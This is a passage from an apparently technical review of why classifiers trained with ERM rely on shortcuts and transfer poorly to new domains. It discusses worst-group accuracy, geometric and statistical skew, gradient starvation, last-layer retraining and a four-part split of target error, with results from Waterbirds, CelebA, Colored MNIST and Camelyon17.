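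All four combinations of bird and background occur in training, so the target is not an entirely new domain. Researchers instead report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination the model classifies least accurately. This equals target accuracy when the target contains only that combination.

A large image network trained with ERM classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. If the worst group was waterbirds on land, as in later experiments, it makes up about 1.2% of the source. A 40% error rate on a group that small adds less than half a percentage point to the average source error, so anyone who looked only at source accuracy would probably miss it.

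The failure is partly classical overfitting. The network got all 56 exceptions right in training but did poorly on new ones, which suggests that it used the background for most images and memorized the rest. The usual remedy for classical overfitting is regularization, and here it made matters worse:

| Training on Waterbirds | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
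| Standard, until convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst training group instead of the average loss, and it requires a group label for each training image. A regularized network can no longer fit every training image. Under ERM, it fails to fit the rare exceptions to the shortcut, because they hardly affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this because those exceptions would then make up the group with the highest loss. This supports the warning by Arjovsky and colleagues that ordinary regularization may favour the shortcut.

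The ERM results also complicate a test proposed earlier, that target accuracy should eventually fall during longer training if the cause is a shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% at early stopping to 60.0% at convergence, and average accuracy also rose. This is the pattern expected from underfitting, but the dataset was built to contain a shortcut. The network seems to have learned the background first and the exceptions later.

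### When the core feature is sufficient

Colored MNIST needs noisy labels to make colour the better predictor. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models use shortcuts even when the core feature determines the label perfectly. They studied tasks that meet five conditions, each of which rules out a simpler explanation for failure. The core feature always gives the right label, and its distribution is the same in every domain. Given the label, the shortcut is independent of the core feature. The shortcut takes only two values in training, and it occupies a separate part of the input from the core feature.

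Their theory concerns linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the features and predict the label from its sign. If some linear classifier fits all the training examples, then given unlimited time, gradient descent on the usual losses approaches the *max-margin classifier*, the one whose boundary lies furthest from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

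In the simplest such task, the core feature and the shortcut each take the value $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it with probability $p$. If the training data contain all four combinations of label and shortcut, the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, however strong the correlation, because the classifier depends on where the points lie and not on how many there are at each location. Classifiers trained on real data do use shortcuts, so real data must differ from this task in some way.

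### Geometric skew

Some real examples are harder than others. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit handwritten digits by shape alone grow with the number of training examples. They suspect but have not proved that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases. When a shortcut is present, the examples it classifies correctly form a majority group and the exceptions form a minority group. The minority tends to contain fewer hard cases because it is smaller. They call this imbalance *geometric skew*.

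Suppose the core feature has the same sign as the label but varies in size, and the shortcut is $+2$ or $-2$. The hardest majority example has a core feature of size 1. The few minority examples all happen to be easy, with core features of size 5 or more. The table shows scores for examples with a positive label. The corresponding examples with a negative label have the same scores with the opposite sign.

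| Example | Core | Shortcut | Score using core only (weights 1 and 0) | Score using both (weights 1/3 and 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest majority example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hardest minority example | 5 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard example in the target | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1/3 |

Both classifiers fit the training data with a score of at least 1. The squared weights add up to 1 for the core-only classifier and 2/9 for the other. The second classifier has the smaller sum, so it is the max-margin solution. It misclassifies the target example because the shortcut now outweighs the core feature.

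Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority group from the core feature, divided by the size needed to fit the whole training set from the core feature. For a shortcut that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight $w_s$ in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac{1}{\kappa}-1.$$

A stronger correlation leaves fewer exceptions, which lowers $\kappa$. At $\kappa=0.04$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. At $\kappa=0.9$, when the minority group is nearly as hard to fit as the full set, the weight is at most about 0.11. For $\kappa$ between about 0.25 and 0.5, the limits barely constrain the weight.

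More training does not remove geometric skew, since unlimited training produces the max-margin classifier. The core feature does not lack information either. The model fits its training data but still misses part of a transferable rule, because the data included too few hard examples in which the shortcut was wrong.

### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, training may stop long before the classifier reaches the max-margin solution. At the start of training, every example has about the same loss, so each has about the same influence on the weights. If the shortcut matches the label in 90% of examples, those examples have more total influence than the rest, and the shortcut's weight grows. Later, the core feature's weight outgrows the shortcut's, but only slowly, because each example's influence shrinks as the model fits it better. Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect *statistical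 skew*.

For the simple four-combination task, the course of training has an exact solution. Let $w_c$ and $w_s$ be the weights on the core feature and the shortcut at time $t$, and let $q=1-p$ be the share of exceptions. With an exponential loss, the classifier's score is $M$ on majority examples and $E$ on exceptions, and

$$\frac{w_s}{w_c}=\frac{M-E}{M+E},\qquad M=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad E=\ln(1+2qt).$$

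With $p=0.9$, the ratio is 0.26 at $t=100$, 0.13 at $t=10{,}000$ and 0.08 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. Halving the ratio requires roughly squaring the training time. With $p=0.6$, the ratio is already 0.04 at $t=100$.

Statistical skew can also be fairly harmless. The core feature always has the larger weight in this task, so reversing the shortcut causes no errors if the shortcut's size stays the same. At $t=100$ and $p=0.9$, the classifier would fail only if the reversed shortcut were almost four times as strong in the target as in the source.

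Statistical skew partly fits both explanations of poor transfer. The model relies on a shortcut, as the overfitting account says, but it does so because it has not trained for long enough, which is a form of underfitting. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, because it speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution. Their suggestion calls for caution, because a very strong penalty of this kind lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

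### Tests on images

Nagarajan and colleagues tested both mechanisms on images. The target accuracy of a max-margin classifier on features of handwritten digits fell steadily as they strengthened the shortcut in the source and then reversed it in the target. They also drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a different pattern for each class. The pattern matched the class in half the training images. A deep network lost at least about 10 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation between pattern and class no longer held.

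An experiment with images of cats and dogs produced a subtle shortcut. The researchers tinted almost all of the 18,000 training images blue and about 20 green, regardless of the animal, and then tested on green images only. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points, although the tint was uncorrelated with the label. The researchers think the network used the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a nearly full-strength copy of the picture in a blue image and a negative of that copy in a green one. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were green.

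Isolating statistical skew required training sets that differed in the number of examples but not in the geometry. The balanced control set contained two copies of each image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that did not. The unbalanced set repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier is the same for both sets. Networks trained on the unbalanced set were nevertheless more sensitive to changes in the shortcut, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

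On CIFAR-10, even the control network, which was trained on balanced data, lost some accuracy when the shortcut changed. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this loss has causes specific to neural networks. Their proof that the two skews account for all failures applies only to linear classifiers on tasks that meet the five conditions.

### Larger models and minority groups

If models overfit the source domains, extra capacity might make the problem worse. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because few of the blond people are men. Most of the experiments used *reweighting*, which gives every group the same total weight in the training loss, regardless of its size.

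The networks trained on CelebA ranged in width from 1 to 96. The narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks, which fitted the training data perfectly, had worst-group errors above 60%. The models trained on Waterbirds were simple classifiers that used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of image features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, while models large enough to fit all the training data had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Larger models had lower average error on both datasets.

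This is close to what the overfitting account predicts, but it depends on reweighting. Under ordinary ERM, worst-group error was above 50% at every size on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Small models already failed on the minority, and larger ones did no worse. Average error still fell, to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds. The results therefore do not show that a larger network trained with ordinary ERM transfers worse than a smaller one.

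In simulations, the researchers generated 3,000 examples with a noisy core feature and a much less noisy shortcut, which matched the label in 90% of cases. Larger models again did worse on the minority, and their error levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. Larger models did better instead when the majority and minority groups were the same size, when the shortcut was sufficiently noisy relative to the core feature, or when the researchers removed the shortcut's signal.

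Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorize. A large model can fit any training set, so reweighting no longer forces it to find a rule that works for the minority. It must memorize the exceptions if it uses the shortcut, or, if it uses a noisy core feature, the examples in every group that the noise would make it misclassify. Memorizing an example requires additional weight, and training favours small weights, so the model learns the shortcut when the majority is large and the shortcut has little noise. A small model cannot memorize many examples, so under reweighting it can fit the minority only by using the core feature.

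They proved a version of this for linear models, in which the worst-group error is at least two thirds for large models and below one quarter for small ones. The proof requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, whereas the simulation used nine.

If this explanation is right, removing majority examples should help large models, because it makes the core feature easier to use. On CelebA, the researchers discarded training images until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with reweighting, had respective errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Large networks could thus learn the core feature from a small fraction of the data once the shortcut no longer helped.

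The earlier worked example illustrated that relying on a shortcut can lower the loss on new source data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves this for regularized linear regression.

### Label noise

Memorization also matters when some labels are wrong. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) studied linear models large enough to fit every training label, including incorrect ones. In their data, the core feature predicts the true label perfectly. The shortcut matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of the examples, and random noise then flips a share $\eta$ of the labels.

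A model that uses only the core feature has to memorize the flipped labels. One that uses only the shortcut has to memorize every example whose final label disagrees with the shortcut. For 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the expected numbers are:

| Labels flipped | Examples to memorize, core feature | Examples to memorize, shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 |
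| 40% | 400 | 420 |

The core feature always requires less memorization than the shortcut, but noise reduces its advantage from 100 examples to 50 and then to 20. In general, the advantage is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ examples out of $n$. Qiao and Low assume that using the core feature takes larger weights than using the shortcut, because a cow is harder to recognize than grass. They prove that once this difference in weight size exceeds the memorization advantage times the average weight size needed to memorize an example, the shortcut solution very probably has the smaller weights overall. Gradient descent tends toward solutions with small weights, so it should then favour the shortcut.

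In Qiao and Low's setting, the shortcut follows the true label and is never a better predictor than the core feature, whereas in Colored MNIST the colour follows the flipped label and is the better predictor. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the core feature in their setting agrees with 75% of the source labels and the shortcut with 70%. A model may therefore learn a shortcut that predicts worse than the core feature even within the source.

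In simulations, label noise increased the error on the minority group much more than on the majority group. More training data reduced both errors despite the noise, as expected from the formula, because the core feature's advantage grows with $n$. More data from the same source domains can therefore reduce reliance on a shortcut, although it would not do so in Colored MNIST.

### Watching the gap open

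Most of these experiments compare models after training. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) instead measured source and target accuracy after every training step. The task was again to tell digits below five from the rest. A single coloured pixel in the upper left corner always revealed the label in source images and was absent from target images. The network had only three channels in each convolutional layer, but it could reach 95% accuracy on images without the pixel.

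In many runs, source and target accuracy rose together for a substantial period and then separated, with target accuracy collapsing late in training. The overfitting account predicts this pattern for longer training, but the opposite happened on Waterbirds. A likely reason is that Waterbirds contains exceptions to the shortcut, which training eventually has to fit, while the planted pixel had none. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in random seed. The two accuracies separated almost at once in some runs and showed no lasting gap in others, and some runs never learned the task.

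Monin then tried to predict the separation without using any target data. A simple classifier took nine measurements from training, including the loss, the network's confidence and the size of its weights, summarized over the last 100 steps. From these it predicted whether a lasting gap of more than five points would begin within the next 200 steps. It was right 74% of the time on held-out runs, and 71% to 72% of the time on two further batches of runs. Half the test cases were positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier given only the length of training so far also scored 50%.

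The 74% applies only to runs that Monin selected because they reached at least 75% source accuracy, developed a lasting gap, and had at least 500 steps before the gap began. This excluded runs in which the gap began early, and selecting the runs required target data. On runs that never developed a gap, the classifier gave a false warning in about 3% of the periods tested, but two of the three batches contained only six and ten such runs.

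The warning signs were also partly specific to the network. When Monin applied the classifier, without retraining, to a different small architecture, its accuracy fell to 58%. A version that used only the network's confidence and related outputs transferred better, with an accuracy of 66% on the original architecture and 65% on the new one. The study shows that source measurements can contain some information about an approaching failure, but not that a similar warning would work for larger networks or for shortcuts with exceptions.

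### From planted shortcuts to hospital data

The hospital markings in Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays show that strong shortcuts also occur in practice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared natural and planted shifts using medical data. It tested ERM and seven specialized methods, most of them forms of domain-invariant learning.

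One task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The models were trained on patients from three US regions and tested on patients from the South. Without any planted feature, ERM scored an AUC of 0.879 in the South, no worse than a model trained there, so there was no natural gap to explain. The researchers then added a feature that copied the label with some errors. In the South, the copy was wrong 90% of the time.

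| Errors in the copied label, by source region | ERM, target AUC | Best specialized method, target AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 10%, 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 40%, 50%, 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 |

The specialized methods had a clear advantage only when the copy was nearly perfect in the source, and even then the best of them did worse than chance. How the researchers chose a model's settings mattered more. The scores in the table come from settings chosen on held-out source data. When the researchers instead chose the settings on a separate group of patients for whom the copy was uninformative, ERM's score in the top row rose from 0.305 to 0.678, and the best specialized method reached 0.733. Zhang and colleagues note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found something similar on Colored MNIST, where most of the gains from specialized methods vanish when researchers choose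 the settings without target data.

The X-ray data had a natural gap. On pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718 at a hospital outside the United States, compared with 0.841 for a model trained on that hospital's own images. The best of seven specialized methods scored 0.756, but ERM did better than all seven on a broader task with eight diagnoses. This may be because these X-rays contain no shortcut strong enough to matter. Qiao and Low found that methods that resist label noise in synthetic tests had no clear advantage over ERM on real data from standard benchmarks, and similarly suggest that shortcuts may do less harm in practice.

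Another experiment weakens that interpretation. Zhang and colleagues removed X-rays so that pneumonia was much more common in men than in women in the source data (20% against 2% in one collection, for example) but equally common in both sexes in the target. A shortcut was therefore certainly available, and its strength differed between the source domains, as invariance methods require. Yet ERM scored 0.640 and the best specialized method only 0.653. Since these methods can fail when a shortcut is present, it is only weak evidence that shortcuts are absent when they don't beat ERM on natural data.

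Experiments with planted shortcuts show that overfitting the source domains can cause poor transfer, even in models with enough capacity to learn the core feature. Their results can't be used to estimate how often this happens under natural shifts, because the experimenters choose how strong the shortcut is, how many exceptions the training data contain and how completely the correlation breaks in the target domain.

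## What a failing model has and has not learned

A network that fails on a target domain may never have learned the core feature, or it may compute the feature but give it too little weight. Target accuracy can be equally poor in both cases. A network that lacks the feature needs more or different training, while one that already computes it may need only a new classifier head, which takes minutes to fit.

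A network that transfers poorly because it has not learned a core feature has underfitted the source domains, even if a shortcut kept it from learning that feature. If the representation contains the core feature but the head relies on the shortcut, the network has overfitted the source domains, and the fault is in its last layer. To tell these cases apart, researchers usually freeze the trained network's representation and fit new heads to it.

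### Gradient starvation

A failing model may not have learned the core feature because of *gradient starvation*, in which learning one feature slows or stops the learning of another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed a theory of it for features that differ in strength.

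The effect follows from cross-entropy, the usual training loss. With two labels, the loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the network's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. The example's influence on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when $m=0$ and 0.0067 when $m=5$. If a shortcut raises $m$ from 0 to 5 on every example, the gradient for all other features shrinks to about 1/75 of its original size. The network then learns very little from these examples about the core feature, even though that feature is as informative as before.

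Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the researchers shifted the classes slightly, so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers, including weight decay, did not bring back the curved boundary.

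Their theory treats a very wide network as approximately linear in its parameters. It splits what the network can learn into separate directions, called features, each with a strength $s_j$ in the training data. Let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature $i$ leaves the network with a weaker response to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, under cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights. The proof uses several approximations, and its features are mathematical directions that need not match anything recognizable, such as shape or colour.

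The definition applies to the model at the end of training, so more training does not fix the failure. This differs from the statistical skew described earlier, which slowly fades as training continues.

A model with only two weights shows a similar effect. Suppose two features always agree with the label, the second has size 1, and training minimizes the average cross-entropy plus 0.005 times the sum of the squared weights. The second feature's weight is 1.96 if the first feature also has size 1, but 0.52 if the first has size 3. With the larger first feature, the model would still give the right answer if that feature were zero in the target domain, but would be confidently wrong if it were reversed. Starvation here leaves the second feature with too little weight but does not remove it. In a deep network, the shortage of gradient also affects the layers that compute the features, and only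 experiments can show whether those layers still learn the core feature.

Pezeshki and colleagues imagine a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows. They see no harm in the network learning the arrows, only in its failing to learn chess as well. On this view, overfitting one feature causes underfitting of another. They add that this starvation of weaker features can be useful when the source and target share the same dominant feature, because learning the weaker ones might only have led to classical overfitting.

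Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the network's scores:

$$\sum_i \ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2.$$

Here $y_i$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), $\hat y_i$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty discourages very confident predictions, which limits the model's reliance on the strongest feature and lets it learn the others. The method was tested on Colored MNIST, where colour is the shortcut.

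| Method | Training accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Unlike spectral decoupling, invariant risk minimization requires a label for each image's source domain. The two methods also reach similar accuracy in different ways. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, networks trained with ERM and with spectral decoupling were each right 9.4% of the time, so both had learned the colour rule. The network trained with invariant risk minimization was right 49.6% of the time, about chance. The network trained with spectral decoupling had kept the shortcut but learned the core feature strongly enough to outweigh it on most images.

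This supports the idea that the model fails on Colored MNIST partly because it underlearns shape. It does not show that a closer fit to the source helps, because training accuracy fell by 21 points. Pezeshki and colleagues also note that the task lets every method use target data to choose its settings, and the balance between colour and shape presumably depends on $\lambda$.

On CelebA, a variant of the method raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The variant had four settings to tune. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy on images altered to fool the network rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images, the source domain, stayed at about 93%.

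### Retraining the last layer

If starvation had kept the core feature out of the representation altogether, no new last layer could recover it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether a new last layer could. They trained a network with ERM on data containing a shortcut, froze every layer but the last, and replaced the last with a new one. They fitted the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and shortcut was equally common. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

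The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

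| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new head | Average, ERM | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new heads roughly matched the worst-group accuracy of a whole network trained with Group DRO, which was 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Most of the failure on those two datasets therefore came from the head. Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the source, fell on all four datasets. The overfitting account predicts this trade-off, since the new head no longer uses a shortcut that worked in the source.

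The method does not solve domain generalization, because it needs data in which the shortcut does not reliably predict the label. Someone has to know what the shortcut is and label held-out examples for it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data to fit the new head worked significantly worse, probably because the network had memorized some of the rare exceptions, which makes its representation of those images a poor guide to new ones. They mention a later method that avoids labelling the shortcut by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

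A second experiment left the head unchanged and removed the shortcut from the test images. The researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images, and tested them on birds against both natural and plain grey backgrounds.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, natural backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
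|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Trained on grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The training data for the network in the third row contained no exceptions to the shortcut, yet the network recognized birds almost as well as one trained on images without backgrounds. On natural images, which showed the same birds, it relied on the background instead.

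These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a photograph dataset that includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned what birds look like before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks without pretraining, on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

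When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top half, and worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new head fitted to balanced data reached high worst-group accuracy with the digits and the clothes, so the representation contained a feature that the original head did not use. The new head did not reach high worst-group accuracy with the cars and trucks. When the top half matched the label in 99% or 95% of training images, a new head came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three tasks.

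Extreme starvation therefore seems to need both a shortcut without exceptions and a core feature that is much harder to learn. With even 1% exceptions, the network learned to tell cars from trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built further examples in which networks suppress a predictive feature, but this doesn't establish how often natural data resemble those examples.

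Their tests on ordinary photographs also show the limits of retraining only a network's last layer, or head. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape. When the two conflicted, a standard network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its head on images with scrambled texture raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The new head thus closed about a fifth of the gap, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 11 points. Either much of the necessary shape information was missing from the representation, or a linear head could not extract it.

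### New heads for new domains

In these experiments the researchers knew what the shortcut was. In standard domain generalization benchmarks, the domains differ in many ways at once and nobody has listed the shortcuts. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) ran a similar test on these benchmarks in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on the source domains with ERM and froze its features. They then fitted a linear head to labelled examples from both the source and target domains, which they call cheating, and tested it on different examples from the target domain.

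The new head improved on the best existing results by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, including the target, although on a few domains it was about 5 points behind. To check whether a linear head could do this with any large set of features, the researchers applied the same procedure to features from the pretrained network, before fine-tuning on the source domains. This did not reliably give good accuracy, so training on the source had added something useful for the target.

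Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that ERM may already learn good enough features, and that the bottleneck is choosing a head. Their result is strong evidence that the features can separate the classes in the target, but weaker evidence that the network learned the core feature, because a head fitted to target labels can also use patterns that hold only in the target. For example, if one hospital's scans of sick patients have an unusual contrast, a head fitted to that hospital's labels can use it, and held-out examples from the same hospital would not reveal the problem.

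Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed DARE, which rescales each source domain's features to have the same spread and correlations, then fits one head to all of them. The target's spread is unknown, so DARE applies the average of the source adjustments to the target's features. The table shows how much a better head can achieve without target labels, comparing DARE with other ways of fitting a head to the same frozen features. Accuracy is averaged over the domains used as the target.

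| Benchmark | ERM | ERM, domains weighted equally | Invariant risk minimization | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

The largest gain is about 3 points, far less than the gain from using target labels. A useful head may exist even if the source data is not enough to identify it. The theoretical bounds have the same problem, but here it is limited to the last layer.

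The column for invariant risk minimization also bears on whether invariance penalties cause underfitting. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied this method to whole networks, it did 5 to 10 points worse than ERM on some DomainNet domains. It did slightly better than ERM when applied to the head alone. The penalty may therefore have interfered with learning the features, as the underfitting account predicts, or it may just be hard to optimize over a deep network. The penalty did little for the head either, since weighting the domains equally gave almost the same gain and accuracy tended to fall as the penalty grew stronger.

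Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted a separate head to each domain and measured how similar the heads were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.78 to 0.86 on PACS but only 0.20 to 0.44 on VLCS. Equalizing the spread of the features raised it to about 0.90 on PACS and 0.59 to 0.72 on VLCS. So a representation can be good enough for each domain separately and still make it hard for one head to work well on all of them.

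### Splitting target error into four parts

Galstyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, turned these comparisons into a measurement. They keep the network's representation fixed and calculate four errors:

| Error | Head | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| $e_0'$ | Original | Source |
| $e_1'$ | New head fitted to the target | Target |
| $e_2'$ | New head fitted to source and target together | Target |
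| $e_3'$ | Original | Target |

The last of these is the ordinary target error. It equals the source error plus three differences:

$$e_3' = e_0' + (e_1'-e_0') + (e_2'-e_1') + (e_3'-e_2').$$

Galstyan and colleagues call $e_0'$ *training set underfitting*. The difference $e_1'-e_0'$ is *test set inseparability*, the extra error that remains even when the head can adapt fully to the target. The difference $e_2'-e_1'$ is *training-test misalignment*, the error added by using one head for both source and target. The remaining error, $e_3'-e_2'$, is *classifier non-invariance*, which comes from choosing the head without seeing the target. In practice, they fit each new head by logistic regression on the network's last hidden layer.

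In these terms, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that most of the failure on Waterbirds came from the choice of head, since a single new head worked for all the groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues' cheating head was trained on both source and target data, so it estimates $e_2'$.

Inseparability and non-invariance do not correspond exactly to underfitting and overfitting. Inseparability means that the representation lacks usable information about the target, but the cause could be a shortcut that kept the network from learning the core feature well, a network that was too small, or target images that are hard to classify. Non-invariance fits the overfitting explanation better, because a different head on the same representation would have worked in both domains.

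Galstyan and colleagues report the underfitting term on held-out source examples, so it includes classical overfitting. A network that fits its training examples perfectly but is wrong on 10% of new source examples would have a "training set underfitting" of 0.10, although it has fitted the training set too closely. Subtracting training error from the term would separate overfitting from underfitting. The term also includes any error that noisy labels make unavoidable.

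#### Camelyon17

Camelyon17, the lymph-node dataset mentioned earlier, has three source hospitals, a fourth for validation and a fifth for the final test. Galstyan and colleagues analysed the last two as unseen domains. They compared a network trained from random initial weights with one pretrained on ImageNet using BYOL, a method that trains image networks without labels. They froze the pretrained network's representation and trained only the head on the hospital images.

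| Network and training | Error, validation hospital | Error, test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, ERM | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| Frozen BYOL features, ERM with weight decay | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Frozen BYOL features, ERM without weight decay | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Frozen BYOL features, invariant risk minimization | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| Frozen BYOL features, estimated floor | 0.123 | 0.062 |

At the test hospital, the best head had an error of 0.070. Fitting a head with the target's labels gave an estimated floor of 0.062 for this representation, so choosing the head without those labels added only about 0.008. If the source error were 0.05, for example, 0.05 of the remaining 0.062 would count as underfitting and 0.012 as a mixture of inseparability and misalignment. The two cannot be separated here, because the paper labels the floor $e_1'$ in the text and $e_2'$ in the table.

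Frozen features also gave a much lower error than the 0.287 of the network trained from random weights. At the validation hospital, with the same weight decay, the gap was only 0.026. The comparison shows that a generic representation can transfer better than one learned from the source hospitals. It does not show which difference between the networks is responsible, because they also had different architectures and only one had been trained on ImageNet.

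For the validation hospital, the non-invariance part of the error is negative (−0.026), because the trained head's error of 0.097 is below the supposed minimum of 0.123. A true minimum cannot exceed the error of an existing head. Galstyan and colleagues acknowledge that logistic regression had failed to find the best head.

The longer version of *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* explains when each part should be positive. With exact minima, misalignment cannot be negative, and neither can non-invariance if the original head is the best one for the source. Inseparability is positive only on average, over random splits of the domains into equal numbers of source and target domains, and only if training finds the best possible fit to the source. Camelyon17 does not have equal numbers of source and target domains. Fitting one head to a single new hospital is easier than fitting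 one to three, so the method probably understates inseparability there.

Inseparability was the largest part of the error on the validation hospital for the networks that did well, and it varied a lot between random seeds. On the test hospital, the choice of head was the largest part in the first few epochs of training from random weights. As training continued, the representations of the different hospitals became harder to tell apart, and the classes at the unseen hospitals sometimes became harder to separate too. This happened even under plain ERM, with no invariance penalty. Galstyan and colleagues suspect that the loss of variety in the representation makes the classes harder to separate, but they say the causal link is unclear.

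#### Colored digits

One variant of Colored MNIST has three digits, and each domain gives each digit its own randomly chosen "colour", a list of 50 numbers. Colour therefore identifies the digit perfectly within a domain but doesn't help in a new one. Most of the methods tested had an error above 0.8 on unseen domains, which is worse than the error of about 0.67 expected from random guessing.

Underfitting and inseparability were close to zero for almost all of these networks. They fitted the source, and a head fitted to the new domain could separate its digits. The error came from misalignment, non-invariance or both. However, low inseparability in this dataset does not prove that a network had learned shape, because colour also identifies the digit within the target domain and the new head could succeed by learning the new colours.

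One method, which penalizes any statistical dependence between the representation and the domain, behaved differently. At close to the right strength, the penalty brought the error to 0.09 in both source and target. The network no longer fit the source almost perfectly, but its target error fell by more than 0.7. The overfitting account predicts both changes. An even stronger penalty caused the representation to collapse and source error to rise, which is underfitting.

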